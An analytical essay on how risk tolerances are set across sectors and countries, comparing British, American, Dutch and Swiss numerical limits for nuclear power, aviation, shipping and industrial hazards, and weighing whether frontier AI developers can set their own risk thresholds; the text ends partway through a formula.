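# Why risk tolerance differs across sectors and countries, and why industry self-regulation cannot set it alone

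## What a risk tolerance is, and the claim that industry cannot set it alone

A risk tolerance, also called a risk threshold or limit, is the highest level of risk that a decision-maker will accept. Regulators of nuclear power and aviation have written such limits down since the 1980s, often as numbers. Efforts to set limits for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, are recent, and people still dispute what the limits should be and who should set them.

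A company that releases a new model necessarily accepts some level of risk, as Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) point out in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*. Their hypothetical example is a 0.01% increase in the risk that a malicious actor acquires a biological weapon by following the model's instructions. If that means one extra chance in 10,000, and the weapon would kill 100,000 people (an invented figure), the expected toll of the release is ten deaths. Hardly any of the dead would be employees or shareholders, and most would be people who had never used the model and whom nobody had asked. The company accepts the risk on their behalf when it releases the model, even if it has never written down a limit.

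### Risk, tolerance and appetite

Risk combines how likely a harm is with how severe it would be. *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001) explains how Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), decides which risks to permit. It distinguishes risk from hazard, which is the potential to cause harm. A flammable liquid is a hazard wherever it is kept, but the risk of an explosion depends on how much of it a firm stores, what it is stored in, and who is nearby.

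Risk appetite is the amount and type of risk that an organisation is willing to take to pursue its aims. A start-up may have a large appetite for financial risk, staking all its money on one product, yet tolerate almost no risk of injuring a customer. Koessler and colleagues note that people in business sometimes use "appetite" and "threshold" to mean the same thing. This does little harm when a firm risks its own money, but when the risk falls on outsiders, the firm's appetite doesn't show how much risk they would accept.

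HSE also separates "tolerable" from "acceptable". A society tolerates a risk when it is willing to live with it for certain benefits and is confident that the risk is worth taking and properly controlled. Some members of that society may still object. A tolerance for public harm is therefore a collective judgment that some of the people exposed will usually disagree with.

### Individual risk, societal risk and the ALARP bands

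Individual risk is the yearly chance that an activity kills one particular exposed person. Societal risk is the yearly chance that a single event kills many people. Societal risk can rise while individual risk stays the same. For example, a thousand villagers might each have a one-in-a-million yearly chance of dying in separate small accidents at a nearby factory. If the danger were instead a single explosion, with the same yearly chance, that would kill all thousand, each villager's individual risk would be unchanged, and so would the expected toll of one death per thousand years. But the societal risk would rise from practically nothing to one in a million. Many regulators set a separate limit for societal risk.

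Many regulators also draw two lines instead of one, which gives three bands. In HSE's version they are:

- **Unacceptable.** HSE rules the activity out whatever its benefits, unless the operator can bring the risk down or there are exceptional reasons to keep the activity. Britain banned the manufacture of 2-naphthylamine, a potent carcinogen, because nobody could control workers' exposure to it with confidence.
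- **Tolerable.** People put up with the risk in return for benefits such as jobs or electricity, provided that the operator assesses it properly, reviews it periodically and keeps it "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). Construction work in Britain around the year 2000 fell in this band.
- **Broadly acceptable.** The risk is comparable to those that people treat as trivial in daily life, and HSE does not usually press for more. The average Briton's risk of dying from the use of gas was this low in the late 1990s.

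ALARP means that the operator must keep reducing a risk until a further reduction would cost grossly more than it gains. In an invented example, a chemical plant in the middle band must fit a £60,000 valve that would prevent £50,000 worth of harm, because the cost is only slightly more than the gain. The plant may refuse to build a £5 million wall that would achieve the same reduction. HSE deliberately tilts the comparison towards safety. Koessler and colleagues cite critics who find ALARP vague and blame it for excessive caution and for stifling innovation. HSE was reviewing its ALARP guidelines for inspectors in June 2025, but said it had no intention of changing the framework's principles.

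The bands combine different moral ideas. The upper line rests on equity, the view that every individual has a right to a certain level of protection, however much others would gain from exposing them to risk. Below that line, utility matters most, and HSE compares costs with benefits. Someone who rejected either idea would draw the bands differently, even using the same accident statistics.

### Risk thresholds and capability thresholds

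Koessler and colleagues suggest that a risk threshold for AI could require that the likelihood of cybercriminals using a model to cause a given amount of economic damage not rise by more than a given number of percentage points. A capability threshold is a level of model ability at which the developer commits to extra safeguards. For instance, a developer might promise tighter security once a model can give usable instructions for acquiring a biological weapon.

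Whether that ability leads to an actual attack depends on how many people want such a weapon, whether they can get access to the model, and how well society has prepared its defences. These factors vary, so the same model can carry different risks in different years or places, but a capability threshold leaves them out. The advantage of a capability threshold is that a developer can test for an ability far more reliably than it can estimate the chance of a rare catastrophe with almost no past incidents to learn from.

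For this reason Koessler and colleagues want companies to use both risk thresholds and capability thresholds. A company would first set a risk threshold, then trace how a model's abilities could lead to harm and find the level of ability at which the risk would cross that threshold. It would rely mainly on this level when deciding about releases. If the company skips the first step, its capability threshold still implies some tolerance for risk, but nobody can tell how much. Companies now largely skip that step. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, find that developers mostly use capability thresholds as a proxy for risk, and that these capture the possibility of harm better than its likelihood.

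Developers also increasingly rely on marginal risk, the risk a model adds to a chosen baseline. If the yearly chance of a serious cyberattack is 5% without the model and 5.2% with it, the marginal risk is 0.2 percentage points. Koessler and colleagues insist on stating the increase in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks means far more deaths than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks.

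A limit on marginal risk alone can allow almost any total risk, depending on the baseline. Ziosi and colleagues report that some developers compare a model with human performance, some with their own previous model, and some with a competitor's. If the baseline moves up with every release, risk can accumulate without anyone noticing. For example, if each of a hundred releases added 0.01 percentage points of risk to the one before, the total would rise by a full percentage point, even though every release passed the same test.

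### Estimating a risk and accepting it

Risk-management standards treat risk analysis and risk evaluation as separate stages. Analysis addresses the technical question of how much a model raises the chance of an attack, and evidence can at least narrow the answer. Evaluation is a value judgment about whether the increase is worth accepting.

Two experts could agree on the figure of one in 10,000 and still disagree about the release. One may care more about the medicines the model could help discover, while the other may give more weight to future generations or think that deep uncertainty calls for more caution. Further tests would not settle their dispute. Koessler and colleagues call such trade-offs thorny and say companies already make them implicitly whenever they decide to develop or deploy a system.

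Estimating a risk cannot be completely separated from making value judgments, so a society that leaves the estimates to engineers also leaves them some of those judgments. HSE concedes that even the best risk assessment contains assumptions, for example about the scope of the study or the relative value of risks and benefits, and that people who do not share them may dismiss the result as illegitimate. Its example is the controversy over a plan to dispose of the Brent Spar oil platform at sea.

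I do not think, however, that this collapses the distinction.

Skill in modelling qualifies an engineer to estimate how likely an attack is, but not to decide how many deaths a benefit is worth. HSE itself says the boundaries between its bands come from deliberation and negotiation, and reflect what stakeholders value as well as what is practicable.

### The claim of Raman and colleagues

The question of who should make that judgment for AI became pressing in May 2024, when sixteen companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, signed the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). They agreed to set thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable", and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds.

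The commitments are voluntary, and the companies set the thresholds themselves. They should do so with input from "trusted actors", including, "as appropriate", the governments of the countries where they have their headquarters. A country with millions of users but no developer of its own is not guaranteed a say. Separately, 27 nations agreed at the same summit to develop shared risk thresholds, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*.

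Prompted by the Seoul commitments, Raman, Madkour and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, argue in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that society cannot leave industry to set risk tolerances alone, because risk appetites and public-safety priorities vary greatly between sectors, types of institution and countries. They give two examples. Infrastructure damage that a richer country could afford may be catastrophic in a poorer one. A system that performs worse for some population groups may cause deep resentment and a loss of trust in institutions, depending on how those groups have been treated in the past.

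Both examples concern the size of the harm at least as much as the willingness to accept it. Even if a poor country and a rich one had the same tolerance for lost lives and livelihoods, the poor country would reach its limit sooner, because the same power grid failure does more damage there. Tolerance itself can also vary. HSE observes that what is unacceptable in one society may be tolerable in another, and that what is tolerable may differ between peace and war.

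The claim that industry cannot set risk tolerance alone still leaves developers a large role. In Raman and colleagues' proposal, developers would estimate the risk of single catastrophic events and show, through safety cases (structured, evidence-backed arguments that a system is safe enough for a stated use), that their models stay within the limits. Researchers and civil society would assess the severity of slower, society-wide harms, and regulators would decide what severity is acceptable.

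### From variation to authority

Set out in steps, the argument runs as follows:

1. The harm that a given failure does, and the amount of harm that people will accept, differ between sectors, institutions and countries.
2. A frontier developer offers its models globally, so its limit covers people in all of these settings.
3. Any single limit will therefore be too loose for some of them or too strict for others.
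4. So industry should not set the limit alone.

The conclusion does not follow from the premises above. Variation in risk tolerance shows that no single limit suits everyone, but it does not settle who should set the limits. A regulator's single limit would not suit everyone either, and an agency in Washington may know as little about a power grid in a poor country as a company in California does. A developer could also, in principle, consult widely and adopt a different limit for each country or use, which would address the variation without a regulator.

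Countries differ in who sets the risk tolerance. In American aviation, Ziosi and colleagues note, the Federal Aviation Administration, not the companies, sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents. Norway's petroleum regulations require each operator to set its own risk acceptance criteria for major accidents. Abrahamsen and Aven (2012) dispute that arrangement in *Why risk acceptance criteria need to be defined by the authorities*, but because it exists, the claim that industry cannot set risk tolerance alone needs an argument.

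Raman and colleagues supply part of an argument that industry cannot set risk tolerance alone. They assert that self-regulation has shown inadequate capacity to evaluate and mitigate systemic harms, but cite no evidence for this at that point. They also cite a survey by Uuk and colleagues (2024) in which, by their account, 51–78% of AI experts agreed that third parties should set the thresholds. The survey measures expert opinion, and a third party need not be a government. Drawing the conclusion from variation in risk tolerance requires premises about incentives, legitimacy and competence.

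The premise about incentives is that a developer collects the revenue from a release while much of the possible harm falls on others, which economists call an externality. If this is right, the developer will tend to set its limit too loosely even when everyone shares the same values, so the argument does not depend on risk tolerance varying. The tendency is weaker when liability and damage to its reputation make the developer bear more of the harm.

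Legitimacy would matter even if a developer's motives were perfect, because the developer would still be accepting risks for people who never authorised it to do so. Koessler and colleagues regard regulators as the most legitimate actors to define risk thresholds. HSE's limit for accidents with many deaths, for example, derives from the risk posed by the industrial installations at Canvey Island, on the Thames. Ministers judged that risk to be just tolerable after Parliament had discussed reports on the installations and the operators had made improvements. No AI company has a comparable procedure. But Parliament has authority only within Britain, while an AI model can also have users in other countries.

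The premise most likely to fail is that regulators are competent. They must be able to choose a sensible limit and check that developers keep to it, but the knowledge they need is divided. According to Koessler and colleagues, companies know what their models can do and how people use them, while governments have the intelligence about attackers and society's weak points. A regulator without access to companies' information could set a worse limit than the companies would, even if it had better motives and a better right to decide.

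## How sectors arrive at different limits

Regulators of older industries also had to set limits on risks they could not measure well. Koessler and colleagues reviewed how they did it in nuclear power, aviation, shipping, spaceflight and the transport of hazardous materials. Some looked at the risks people already accepted, and a few weighed costs against benefits. Most appear to have copied a limit from another industry or country.

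### Starting from risks that people already accept

*The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1988, revised 1992) explains how Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) started from accident statistics when it set limits for nuclear power. A yearly risk of death of about 1 in 1,000 was then the most that any large group of British workers ordinarily accepted. Only fishermen and a few small groups, such as divers and demolition workers, ran a higher risk. HSE made 1 in 1,000 its upper limit for workers. It set the limit for members of the public ten times lower, at 1 in 10,000, which happened to match the average risk of dying in a traffic accident. It considered risks below 1 in a million, roughly the risk of being electrocuted at home, broadly acceptable.

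HSE chose the factor of ten by judgment, and a factor of five or fifty would have fitted the same statistics. Michael Barnes, who led the public inquiry into a proposed reactor at Hinkley Point, wanted a limit of 1 in 100,000 for the public. HSE kept 1 in 10,000 for large industrial plants in general, but adopted Barnes's figure as a benchmark for new nuclear stations, noting that they could broadly achieve it.

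The engineer Chauncey Starr had given this method its best-known form in 1969. He assumed that society had already reached a nearly optimal balance between the risks and benefits of familiar activities through trial and error. If so, accident records would show how much risk people accept for a given benefit. From American data, Starr concluded that acceptable risk rises with roughly the cube of the benefit, so people accept about eight times the risk for twice the benefit. For the same benefit, the public also seemed willing to accept about a thousand times more risk from voluntary activities, such as skiing, than from involuntary hazards, such as food preservatives.

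Otway and Cohen (1975), in *Revealed Preferences*, reran Starr's numbers and got different curves from the same data. Part of Starr's evidence was that miners in more dangerous jobs earned more, but Starr had counted the whole wage as payment for danger. When Otway and Cohen subtracted $2 an hour as ordinary pay for the work, risk rose in simple proportion to the extra pay rather than to its cube. For voluntary activities they found a power of 1.8. The curve for involuntary risks rested on four points, and for one of them, natural hazards, Starr had no measured benefit. The other three points gave roughly a sixth power. Estimates of benefit also varied widely with the method used. Starr valued electricity at about $1,000 per American, while another plausible method gave about $100. Otway and Cohen concluded that some relationship between risk and benefit clearly exists, but that a simple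 formula for it is unlikely. They added that Starr had included sensible caveats, which people who cited the work often left out.

Accident records show which risks people live with, but people may live with a risk because they do not know about it or have no alternative. Better data would not have solved this problem. In 1978 Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and colleagues therefore asked people directly. Seventy-six members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic organisation, judged the risks and benefits of 30 activities and technologies and gave the level of risk they would find acceptable. They thought most current risks were too high, which contradicts Starr's assumption of a near-optimal balance between risks and benefits. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein report in *The Psychometric Study of Risk Perception* that other surveys consistently found the same dissatisfaction. The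 surveys did support Starr's view that people will tolerate more risk from activities they consider highly beneficial.

Surveys are also flawed, because someone who asks for a safer car on a questionnaire does not have to pay for it. A regulator may therefore set a limit too loosely by relying on accident records, or too strictly by relying on surveys.

### Copying a limit, and how aviation reached one in a billion

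American and European regulators accept at most a one-in-a-billion chance, per hour of flight, of each failure condition that would be catastrophic for an airliner. An appendix to *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration, traces this limit to British work on Concorde in the 1960s.

The British authority started from the view that a severe accident happened about once in every million flight hours. It estimated that failures of the aircraft's own systems caused about a tenth of these accidents, and reasoned that such failures should therefore cause less than one severe accident per 10 million hours. A manufacturer could in principle have calculated the probability of every hazard and added them up, but the authority found this impractical. It assumed instead that an airliner has no more than 100 system failure conditions that could be catastrophic,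 and gave each an equal share:

1 in 1,000,000 × 1/10 ÷ 100 = 1 in 1,000,000,000 per flight hour

The calculation starts with an accident rate that passengers at the time already tolerated, so it too depends on accepted risk. The figure of 100 failure conditions was chosen for convenience. If an aircraft had 1,000 such conditions, each exactly at the limit, its systems could cause a severe accident once every million flight hours, ten times as often as the authority intended.

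The FAA has kept the Concorde values because aircraft designed with them have proved acceptably safe in service. But it warns that the values are not goals for the accident rate, and that meeting them is not enough. No single failure, however improbable, may lead to a catastrophe. And if experience shows that a supposedly one-in-a-billion failure can happen, the FAA and the designees who do some of its checking will not accept a calculation to the contrary.

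According to the International Federation of Airworthiness, the European Union's aviation regulator plans to apply the same limit of one in a billion to small electric aircraft that take off vertically and carry passengers over congested areas. But the figure of 100 failure conditions describes a typical large aircraft. If an air taxi had only 20 (an invented number), the same limit would hold its total risk from system failures to a fifth of an airliner's. That lower total might be sensible for a vehicle that flies over crowds, but the regulator would not have chosen it deliberately.

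Koessler and colleagues report that many regulators, including those for shipping, use 1 in a million a year as a limit on individual risk, and suggest copying as the likely reason. If these regulators took the number from the same source, their agreement provides no more support for it than one regulator's use of it would. Limits on accidents that kill many people at once vary far more, especially between countries.

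### Weighing costs against benefits

A regulator who weighs costs against benefits has to decide how much benefit justifies a death. Few have tried to do this systematically. The main exception is shipping, where regulators based their ratio of benefit to deaths on aviation's, because aviation had good statistics and an excellent safety record. They used company revenue as a measure of the benefit to society, calculated how much benefit aviation produced per death, and applied that ratio to ships.

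Suppose, with invented figures, that airlines earn $500 billion in a year in which 500 people die. Aviation then produces $1 billion of benefit per death. By the same standard, a class of ships that earns $20 billion a year could cause up to 20 deaths a year. This method assumes that aviation balances benefit and risk correctly and applies that balance to other sectors, so it is less independent of the other methods than it appears.

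Revenue is also a poor measure of benefit for some industries. Koessler and colleagues point out that many benefits AI might bring, such as fundamental scientific advances, may never appear in a company's accounts. A limit based on revenue would then be too strict. It could also be too loose when a company earns a great deal from a product that does society little good.

US nuclear regulators avoided part of this difficulty by comparing nuclear power with coal, its main competitor. Electricity is equally useful whether it comes from coal or uranium, so they could compare the risks without valuing the benefit. This works only where there is already another way to do the same job. A hospital could compare an AI system that reads X-rays with the radiologists who read them now, but a general-purpose model has no single predecessor.

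### Putting the figures in the same units

Each sector expresses the number these methods produce in a different unit. Two of the sources in the table below are new. *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026), a consultation draft from Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), gives the regulator's limits. *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, by Behrens and Özcan, compares nuclear power with aviation, food and medicines.

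| Sector | Limit | What the limit applies to | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airliners | 1 in a billion | Each catastrophic system failure condition, per flight hour | FAA |
| UK nuclear power | 1 in 10,000 (upper line) and 1 in a million (lower line) | Death of one person from an accident, per year | ONR |
| US nuclear power | 1 in 10,000 | Damage to the reactor core, per reactor per year | Behrens and Özcan |
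| US nuclear power | 1 in a million | A large release of radioactivity, per reactor per year | Behrens and Özcan |
| US rocket launches | 1 in 10,000 | Debris, toxic release and blast together, during a launch | Koessler and colleagues |
| Shipping | 1 in a million | Death of one person, per year | Koessler and colleagues |

The figure of 1 in 10,000 appears three times, with a different meaning each time. The British limit applies to the risk of a death, while the American one applies to the risk of damage to a reactor core, which may harm nobody outside the plant. For example, the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania badly damaged a core but caused no immediate deaths.

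American regulators used to limit rocket risk to 30 in a million for each of the three hazards. They replaced these limits with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three together. The total permitted risk barely changed, rising from 90 to 100 in a million, though a reader comparing only the old and new limits would think it had more than tripled.

Aviation's limit looks much stricter than Britain's nuclear limits mainly because it is stated per flight hour rather than per person per year. The Concorde calculation allowed one severe accident from system failures per 10 million flight hours. On the pessimistic assumption that such an accident kills everyone on board, a passenger who flies ten hours a year runs a yearly risk of death of 1 in a million, the same as the lower British nuclear line. A pilot who flies 800 hours a year runs a risk of 1 in 12,500, well below the 1 in 1,000 that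 HSE regards as just tolerable for workers.

The comparison changes again when risk is counted per machine instead of per person. An airliner that flies 3,000 hours a year could have a yearly probability of catastrophic system failure of about 1 in 3,300, three times the American limit for core damage per reactor. These conversions all exclude accidents with causes other than system failure, which were nine times as common in the British estimate.

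### What makes a risk harder to tolerate

Some differences remain after conversion, many of them because people come to be exposed to risks in different ways. Solo rock climbing for five hours every weekend carries a yearly risk of death of about 1 in 100, according to the Health and Safety Executive, which is a hundred times its upper limit for the public. Climbers choose that risk and enjoy the climb, whereas people who live near a chemical plant may not have chosen the plant or its products. Starr's estimate that people accept voluntary risks a thousand times greater than involuntary ones is doubtful, however. Otway and Cohen note that the curves fitted to the two groups of activities cross, so no single ratio holds.

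Voluntariness is one of several features that matter. Slovic and colleagues asked people to rate hazards on many features and found that the ratings were correlated. For instance, hazards that people rated as voluntary also tended to seem controllable and well known. Factor analysis reduced most of the variation to two dimensions: how much dread a hazard evokes, and how poorly people think it is understood. Some studies found a third, the number of people exposed. Dread was the best predictor of policy preferences, with people wanting stricter regulation of hazards that evoked more of it.

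Experts judged risk mostly by the expected number of deaths per year, while laypeople also considered the potential for catastrophe and the threat to future generations. When researchers asked laypeople to estimate yearly deaths, their answers were fairly close to the technical estimates, so correcting their statistics would not have removed the disagreement.

Slovic and colleagues expected the Three Mile Island accident to cause few if any cancer deaths, yet it affected the structure and viability of the entire American nuclear industry. Analysts had proposed measuring the social cost of an accident by raising the number of deaths to some power. With a power of 2, an accident that killed 100 people would count as much as 10,000 separate deaths. No such formula could have predicted the reaction to an accident that killed nobody at the time. Slovic and colleagues suggest that people treated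 the accident as a sign of future trouble with a technology they did not understand.

Critics have doubted that this research explains what it claims to. Mary Douglas and Aaron Wildavsky argued that it neglects the social processes by which a society selects some risks to fear and ignores others. Harry Otway and Kerry Thomas argued, more cynically, that disputes about risk are often really about whether the institutions making decisions are legitimate and who benefits. If Otway and Thomas are right, people could come to tolerate a risk they had rejected because a regulator won their trust, even if the technology stayed the same. Slovic and colleagues accept that their work cannot resolve every policy question.

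Limits also depend on who would be harmed. A dam endangers the people who live below it, while many people who use its water or electricity live elsewhere. Averaging the risk over everyone would hide this difference. Regulators sometimes set stricter limits for people who cannot easily protect themselves. American oil and gas facilities, for example, face tighter limits where the people at risk are in schools, hospitals or prisons.

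Past disasters also affect the limits a sector adopts. Behrens and Özcan observe that several high-risk industries acquired formal limits surprisingly late, often only after an accident had drawn public attention. The United States introduced safety guidelines for federally owned dams in 1978, after several major dam failures, including the collapse of the Teton Dam in 1976. Regulators can learn about a hazard from a disaster, but if two industries are equally dangerous and one has been luckier, the lucky one may keep looser rules for decades.

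### Considered choice or inconsistency

Some differences between sectors may not reflect anything people care about. A 1995 study by Tammy Tengs and colleagues compared what some 500 life-saving measures in the United States cost per year of life saved. Costs varied by orders of magnitude, even between measures of the same type. Controls on toxic substances typically cost far more per year of life saved than medical care or injury prevention.

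The objection is that differences this large waste lives. Suppose one programme saves a year of life for $20,000 and another for $2 million (invented figures). Moving $2 million from the second to the first would gain 100 years of life and lose one. Many people would pay something extra to prevent an involuntary, dreaded death from poisoning, but few would sacrifice 99 years of other people's lives for it if asked openly to make that trade. Often nobody asks them, because separate agencies run the programmes under separate laws and budgets.

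Some of the variation may still be deliberate. Years of life saved is a crude measure that leaves out injuries, damage to nature, and whether the victims agreed to the risk. An industry that imposes a hazard on its neighbours may also owe them protection that a cost comparison would not justify. A useful test is whether anyone can give a reason for a difference and defend its approximate size. HSE's stricter limit for the public has a clear reason, because workers are paid for their risk and a plant's neighbours are not. It is harder to justify a factor of ten over a factor of five, but the difference is far smaller than a factor of a thousand.

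For AI, this objection supports setting limits in common units. Koessler and colleagues argue that if a developer expressed its limits for cyberattacks and biological weapons in expected deaths or economic damage, it could direct its safety spending to where it would prevent the most harm. Capability thresholds set separately for each danger may unintentionally permit very different levels of risk.

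### Different institutions, the same tool

Risk tolerance also differs within a sector, because institutions have different duties and different things to lose. For example, they might disagree about whether to use an AI tool that flags signs of danger in technical documents but misses one sign in a hundred.

A drug regulator might use a tool that makes some errors to speed up the review of a medicine for a fatal disease that has no other treatment. Patients will die during a slow review, so the regulator could reasonably accept some missed side effects. It should be much less willing to accept them for a cold remedy, whose users would recover anyway. An army in combat might accept the same error rate when sorting intelligence reports, because a late warning can be as deadly as a missed one, but that reason would not apply in a peacetime exercise.

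By contrast, an electricity company that checks maintenance records at a nuclear plant can usually wait for a human inspector, and it could lose the plant and its licence if it missed one crack. It is also likely to take its limit from the regulator. When EDF Energy assessed a reactor design for Britain, it adopted numerical targets from the regulator's safety principles as its own design objectives. ONR expects operators to have their own criteria and says these need not match its own, but its inspectors look closely at any plant whose risk is above the upper line.

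A start-up that uses the tool to check its own product may accept more misses than any of these. It may run out of money if it waits for a better tool, and if the product fails, its investors can lose only what they put in. But once a hospital uses the product, a failure can also harm patients, so the risk is no longer only the investors' concern.

### One AI model in three settings

A general-purpose AI model can be used in all of these settings at once. Ziosi and colleagues note that the AI risk framework from NIST, the US standards agency, allows separate profiles for sectors such as finance and healthcare, because use and context vary. Suppose a developer's tests show one seriously wrong answer in every 10,000 requests, and assume, in the developer's favor, that the rate is the same for every task.

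An office uses the model to draft 1,000 letters a day. About one letter every ten days is seriously wrong, and the person who signs the letters will probably catch it. Few people would want a regulator involved.

A group of hospitals uses the model for triage, deciding which emergency patients a doctor should see first. If it handles 10,000 patients a month, it misjudges about one of them, and that patient may die in the waiting room. Whether this is tolerable depends largely on the alternative. If nurses working alone would misjudge twenty, rejecting the model would harm more patients than using it. The hospitals would still have to check whether the model's mistakes affect the same kinds of patients as the nurses' mistakes.

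A grid operator that lets the model make one control decision a minute can expect a serious error about once a week, and a single error might black out a region. If the operator will accept only one such error in a hundred years, it needs a system about 5,000 times more reliable than the model. It could add a second system that catches all but one in 5,000 errors, but this works only if the two systems fail independently. A second copy of the same model would probably make the same mistake at the same moment. The FAA recommends that aircraft manufacturers check for shared causes of failure, such as a common design mistake, before they multiply the failure probabilities of separate systems.

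The developer could not have derived the three limits from its test result alone, because they also depend on who reads the letters, how often nurses misjudge patients, and what a wrong command would switch off. A developer could refuse to sell to grid operators or require them to install safeguards, but the people who run the hospitals and the grid have most of this information. Koessler and colleagues therefore see the strongest case for imposing limits on the developer itself where a single event could cause large-scale harm and no company further down the supply chain could be held accountable.

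## Why countries accept different levels of risk

European regulators largely agree on how much risk an industrial plant may impose on one neighbour. The Danish Environmental Protection Agency (2009) found that European practice had converged on a yearly risk of death below 1 in a million. Countries agree much less on the acceptable risk of disasters. For an accident that kills 1,000 people, the long-standing Dutch limit is 10,000 times stricter than the British one.

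### How a limit falls as the death toll rises

Regulators usually draw a limit on societal risk as a line on a graph. The horizontal axis shows a number of deaths, N, and the vertical axis shows F, the yearly frequency of accidents that kill N or more people. TU Delft's *Safety Standards*, part of a Dutch university's online textbook, gives the general formula for the line:

F(N) = C / N^a

C is the highest frequency allowed for accidents that kill at least one person, and a determines how steeply the limit falls as the death toll rises. If a is 1, which engineers call risk-neutral, an accident that kills ten times as many people must be ten times rarer. If a is 2, it must be a hundred times rarer. An exponent above 1 expresses extra aversion to large disasters, so 1,000 deaths in one explosion count for more than 1,000 deaths in separate car crashes.

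HSE regards a major industrial site as intolerable if the chance of an accident there killing 50 or more people is above 1 in 5,000 a year. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, a since-withdrawn guide for inspectors of major hazard sites, drew a line with an exponent of 1 through that point on the graph. C is then 50 ÷ 5,000, or 0.01, and the limit for 1,000 deaths is 0.01 ÷ 1,000, or 1 in 100,000 a year.

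The Dutch guide value has a C of 0.001 and an exponent of 2. For 1,000 deaths, it gives 0.001 ÷ 1,000², or 1 in a billion a year. The table also includes an American proposal for transporting hazardous materials by rail, from the Federal Railroad Administration's *Evaluation of Risk Acceptance Criteria for Transporting Hazardous Materials* (2020). Its upper limit has the same C as the Dutch guide value but an exponent of 1.

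| Deaths in one accident | British limit, per year | Proposed US rail limit, per year | Dutch guide value, per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 or more | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 100 or more | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10 million |
| 1,000 or more | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in a million | 1 in a billion |

Suppose a plant has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of an accident that kills 20 people, and a 1 in a million chance of one that kills 200. The British limits for these death tolls are 1 in 2,000 and 1 in 20,000, so the plant is well within both. The Dutch limits are 1 in 400,000 and 1 in 40 million, and the plant exceeds both by a factor of about 40.

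The steeper slope explains only part of the difference. At 50 deaths, the one point that HSE chose, the Dutch line is already 500 times stricter. Between 50 and 1,000 deaths, the slope widens the gap by a further factor of 20.

Extra aversion to disasters also means accepting more expected deaths from smaller accidents than from large ones. The Dutch line allows ten depots that could each kill 100 people to cause, in total, a hundred times as many expected deaths as one depot that could kill 1,000. This is hard to defend if every death matters equally. A defender could reply that a disaster overwhelms hospitals and can destroy a whole community, which a count of deaths leaves out. HSE noted in its guidance that recent research had questioned building such aversion into a formula, and told inspectors to rely on the expected number of deaths instead.

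### The widest reported range

In the American rail report, Brian Ehrhart and colleagues at Sandia National Laboratories surveyed risk limits around the world. Citing that survey, Koessler and colleagues report that the acceptable frequency for an accident with 1,000 deaths ranges from 1 in a million a year in Britain to 1 in 100 billion in Switzerland. Both countries also set a higher frequency above which they consider the risk unacceptable, 1 in 10,000 a year in Britain and 1 in a billion in Switzerland.

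The two countries differ by a factor of 100,000 on either line, but national attitudes may not explain all of the difference. The British figures apply to the transport of dangerous substances, and the Swiss ones to fixed installations and tunnels. Britain's own upper limit is ten times looser for transport than for industrial sites, where its criterion implies a limit of 1 in 100,000.

Countries that accept the same level of risk can also appear to differ because they measure it in different units. Dutch rules require the risk of transport routes to be calculated per kilometre, whereas the Federal Railroad Administration report recommends adding it up over the whole route. Imagine two railways, one 10 kilometres long and the other 1,000, that each have a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of the same deadly accident. The longer line's risk per kilometre is a hundred times lower, although the expected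 number of deaths is the same on both.

### What the limits do in practice

A strict numerical risk limit does not necessarily make a country safer. Ale (2005), in *Tolerable or Acceptable*, compared British and Dutch regulation of industrial accidents and found that land use and levels of risk ended up very similar, despite widely different legal and historical settings. Ale also warned that the same number can mean different things in different countries.

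One reason is that neither country treated its societal limit as a ban. In estimates from the late 2000s, about 50 of Britain's roughly 1,400 major hazard installations exceeded the limit of 1 in 5,000. Under its policy, HSE did not force operators to reduce a risk that was high only for society as a whole. It asked them to make cheap improvements voluntarily and expected larger gains when old plants were replaced.

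The Dutch line was also a guide value, as explained in *Veranderingen externe veiligheidsbeleid* (2020), a briefing for local authorities by Landelijk Platform Veilige Leefomgeving. A municipality could approve a project above the line if it gave reasons. According to TU Delft, it also had to justify a project below the line.

Decisions about new housing depend more on individual risk, on which the two countries are much closer. Dutch rules do not allow homes where the yearly risk of death exceeds 1 in a million. HSE generally advises against new housing where the risk exceeds 10 in a million, has no safety objection below 1 in a million, and looks more closely at cases in between. It can be stricter about new homes than about existing ones because refusing planning permission costs little compared with rebuilding a chemical plant.

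Dutch law has since moved away from the curve with the Environment and Planning Act, which took effect on 1 January 2024 (Gemeenteblad, 2024). Authorities must still consider the chance that an accident kills ten or more people, but they no longer have to calculate the curve, according to NIPV's *Impact van de Omgevingswet op externe veiligheid* (2020). They can instead use "attention areas", zones around a hazardous activity where a fire, explosion or toxic cloud could kill people indoors. The government made the change after an evaluation concluded that the curve meant little to administrators and citizens, the Landelijk Platform Veilige Leefomgeving reports.

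The old guide value is still in use. The province of South Holland wrote it into its own policy, as its *Overzicht van de veranderingen tussen de huidige en toekomstige beleidsregels externe veiligheid* shows. Many municipalities also still consider the level of group risk, the Dutch term for societal risk, when they decide whether a new building needs protection against fire or blast.

Den Breejen (2025), a safety consultant, argues in *Groepsrisico beschouwen voor de afweging van maatregelen bij transportroutes* that using group risk to choose safety measures makes little sense for small projects. Along a railway, the calculation covers about 52 hectares, while a typical project occupies one or two. Whether a new building needs a fire-resistant wall can therefore depend on an existing building 500 metres away.

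### Why the limits differ

**The number of hazards.** A country that wants to cap its national death toll has to divide the total among its hazardous sites. A Dutch advisory committee on flood defences proposed a way to do this, which TU Delft sets out. The committee capped the expected number of deaths per year plus three standard deviations, a measure of how far a bad year could depart from the average. For a limit with an exponent of 2, dividing the cap among n independent sites gives:

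C = (100β / 3√n)²

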